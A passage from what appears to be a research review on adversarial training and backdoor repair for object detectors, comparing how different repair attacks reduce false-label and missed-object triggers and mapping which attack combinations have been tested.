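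The method is closer to averaging over the two errors than to choosing one, although Dunnett and colleagues describe it as a soft choice that becomes nearly all-or-nothing when one error is much easier. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the two losses can differ by at most 1. With a cutoff of 0.3, the weight on mislabeling stays between 43% and 67%.

They tested the repairs on FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO, using 500 clean images from PASCAL VOC or 100 from MTSD, a dataset of traffic signs. The table gives the median percentage of cases in which the trigger still worked after the repair, so lower is better. Some versions include an extra training loss that pushes the correct class above the cutoff and wrong classes below it:

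| Attack used for the repair | Extra loss | VOC, false label | VOC, missed object | Signs, false label | Signs, missed object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | No | 31.9 | 36.7 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| Classification loss | Yes | 17.4 | 38.5 | 0.9 | 11.2 |
| Matched to both errors | No | 64.9 | 36.4 | 23.9 | 13.8 |
| Matched to both errors | Yes | 12.6 | 37.9 | 1.4 | 25.1 |

Matching the attack to the possible errors did not help consistently. Without the extra loss, the matched attack was much worse against false labels than the plain classification attack. With the extra loss, it was better on VOC but left more than twice as many missed objects on traffic signs. On VOC, it restored the correct label for 67.6% of objects with a false-label trigger, compared with 56.5%.

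Protection against one error can fail to carry over to another. The extra loss, combined with the matched attack, cut the success rate of false-label triggers on VOC from 64.9% to 12.6%, but had almost no effect on triggers that hide objects. On traffic signs, it made hidden objects more common.

Raising the full detector loss worked somewhat less well against false labels than raising the classification loss alone, and about equally well against missed objects. This is plausible because the classification term already dominates the full loss in FCOS and YOLOv5. Dunnett and colleagues also regard any change to box positions as unwanted, since neither kind of backdoor moves boxes.

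The experiment provides evidence that a developer can weaken two kinds of error without knowing which one to expect, and that the same repair can work much better for one than for the other. It can't show which attack makes a detector robust to ordinary perturbations, because Dunnett and colleagues measured whether a planted trigger still works and didn't attack the repaired detectors with new perturbations. They also kept the backbone fixed during the repair, whereas much of the robustness in ordinary adversarial training seems to depend on the backbone. They didn't study backdoors that create false objects.

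### Which errors remain after training

Another approach is to examine the errors that a trained detector still makes. Li and colleagues ran a class attack on MS-COCO images against the Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR models that they had trained with robust backbones on total-loss attacks. They sorted the errors with the dataset's analysis tool, which relaxes the scoring rules step by step, ignoring first badly placed boxes, then confusion between classes, then false detections on the background. The improvement at each step shows how much that type of error had lowered the score, and any shortfall left at the end is due to missed objects.

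In all three detectors, the attack mainly caused missed objects and confusion with the background. Wrong labels were less important, despite the name "class attack". This fits the way these detectors use the classification loss, which also covers whether a candidate box contains an object. The result also suggests that their remaining weakness lies more in telling objects from background than in telling classes apart. Li and colleagues recommend new designs for separating objects from background, and training aimed at small objects.

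Under the class attack, the three detectors lost the largest share of their average precision on small objects. They kept 37% to 42% of it on small objects and 54% to 55% on large ones. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness at each size follows accuracy on clean images. That is broadly true of the absolute scores, but it doesn't account for the greater proportional loss on small objects.

The breakdown covers one test attack and one kind of training attack, so we can't tell from it whether other attacks would have left different errors. Training on vanishing and fabrication attacks would target the two most common errors directly, but it might add little if class attacks already cause the same errors during training.

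### Combinations that nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have trained a detector on small vanishing perturbations and tested it against the other goals. The table shows which combinations researchers have measured, counting only attacks that spread small changes over the whole image unless it says otherwise. DAG counts as a mislabeling attack, as it does in Winter and colleagues' survey of attacks:

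| Trained on | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabeling | Box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | No | No | No | No |
| Fabrication | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mislabeling | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Class attack | No | No | DAG only | Yes |
| Box attack | No | No | DAG only | Yes |
| Objectness attack | No | Yes | No | No |
| Total-loss attack | Patches and clothing only | No | DAG only | Yes |
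| MTD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

MTD has the only complete row in the table. Most of its entries come from Lébé and colleagues, who tested a single type of detector. The "yes" entries for training on fabrication and mislabeling come from Winter and colleagues, who may not have crafted their test images against the trained weights. For detectors with a separate objectness score, nobody has measured whether training against false objects makes real ones easier to hide.
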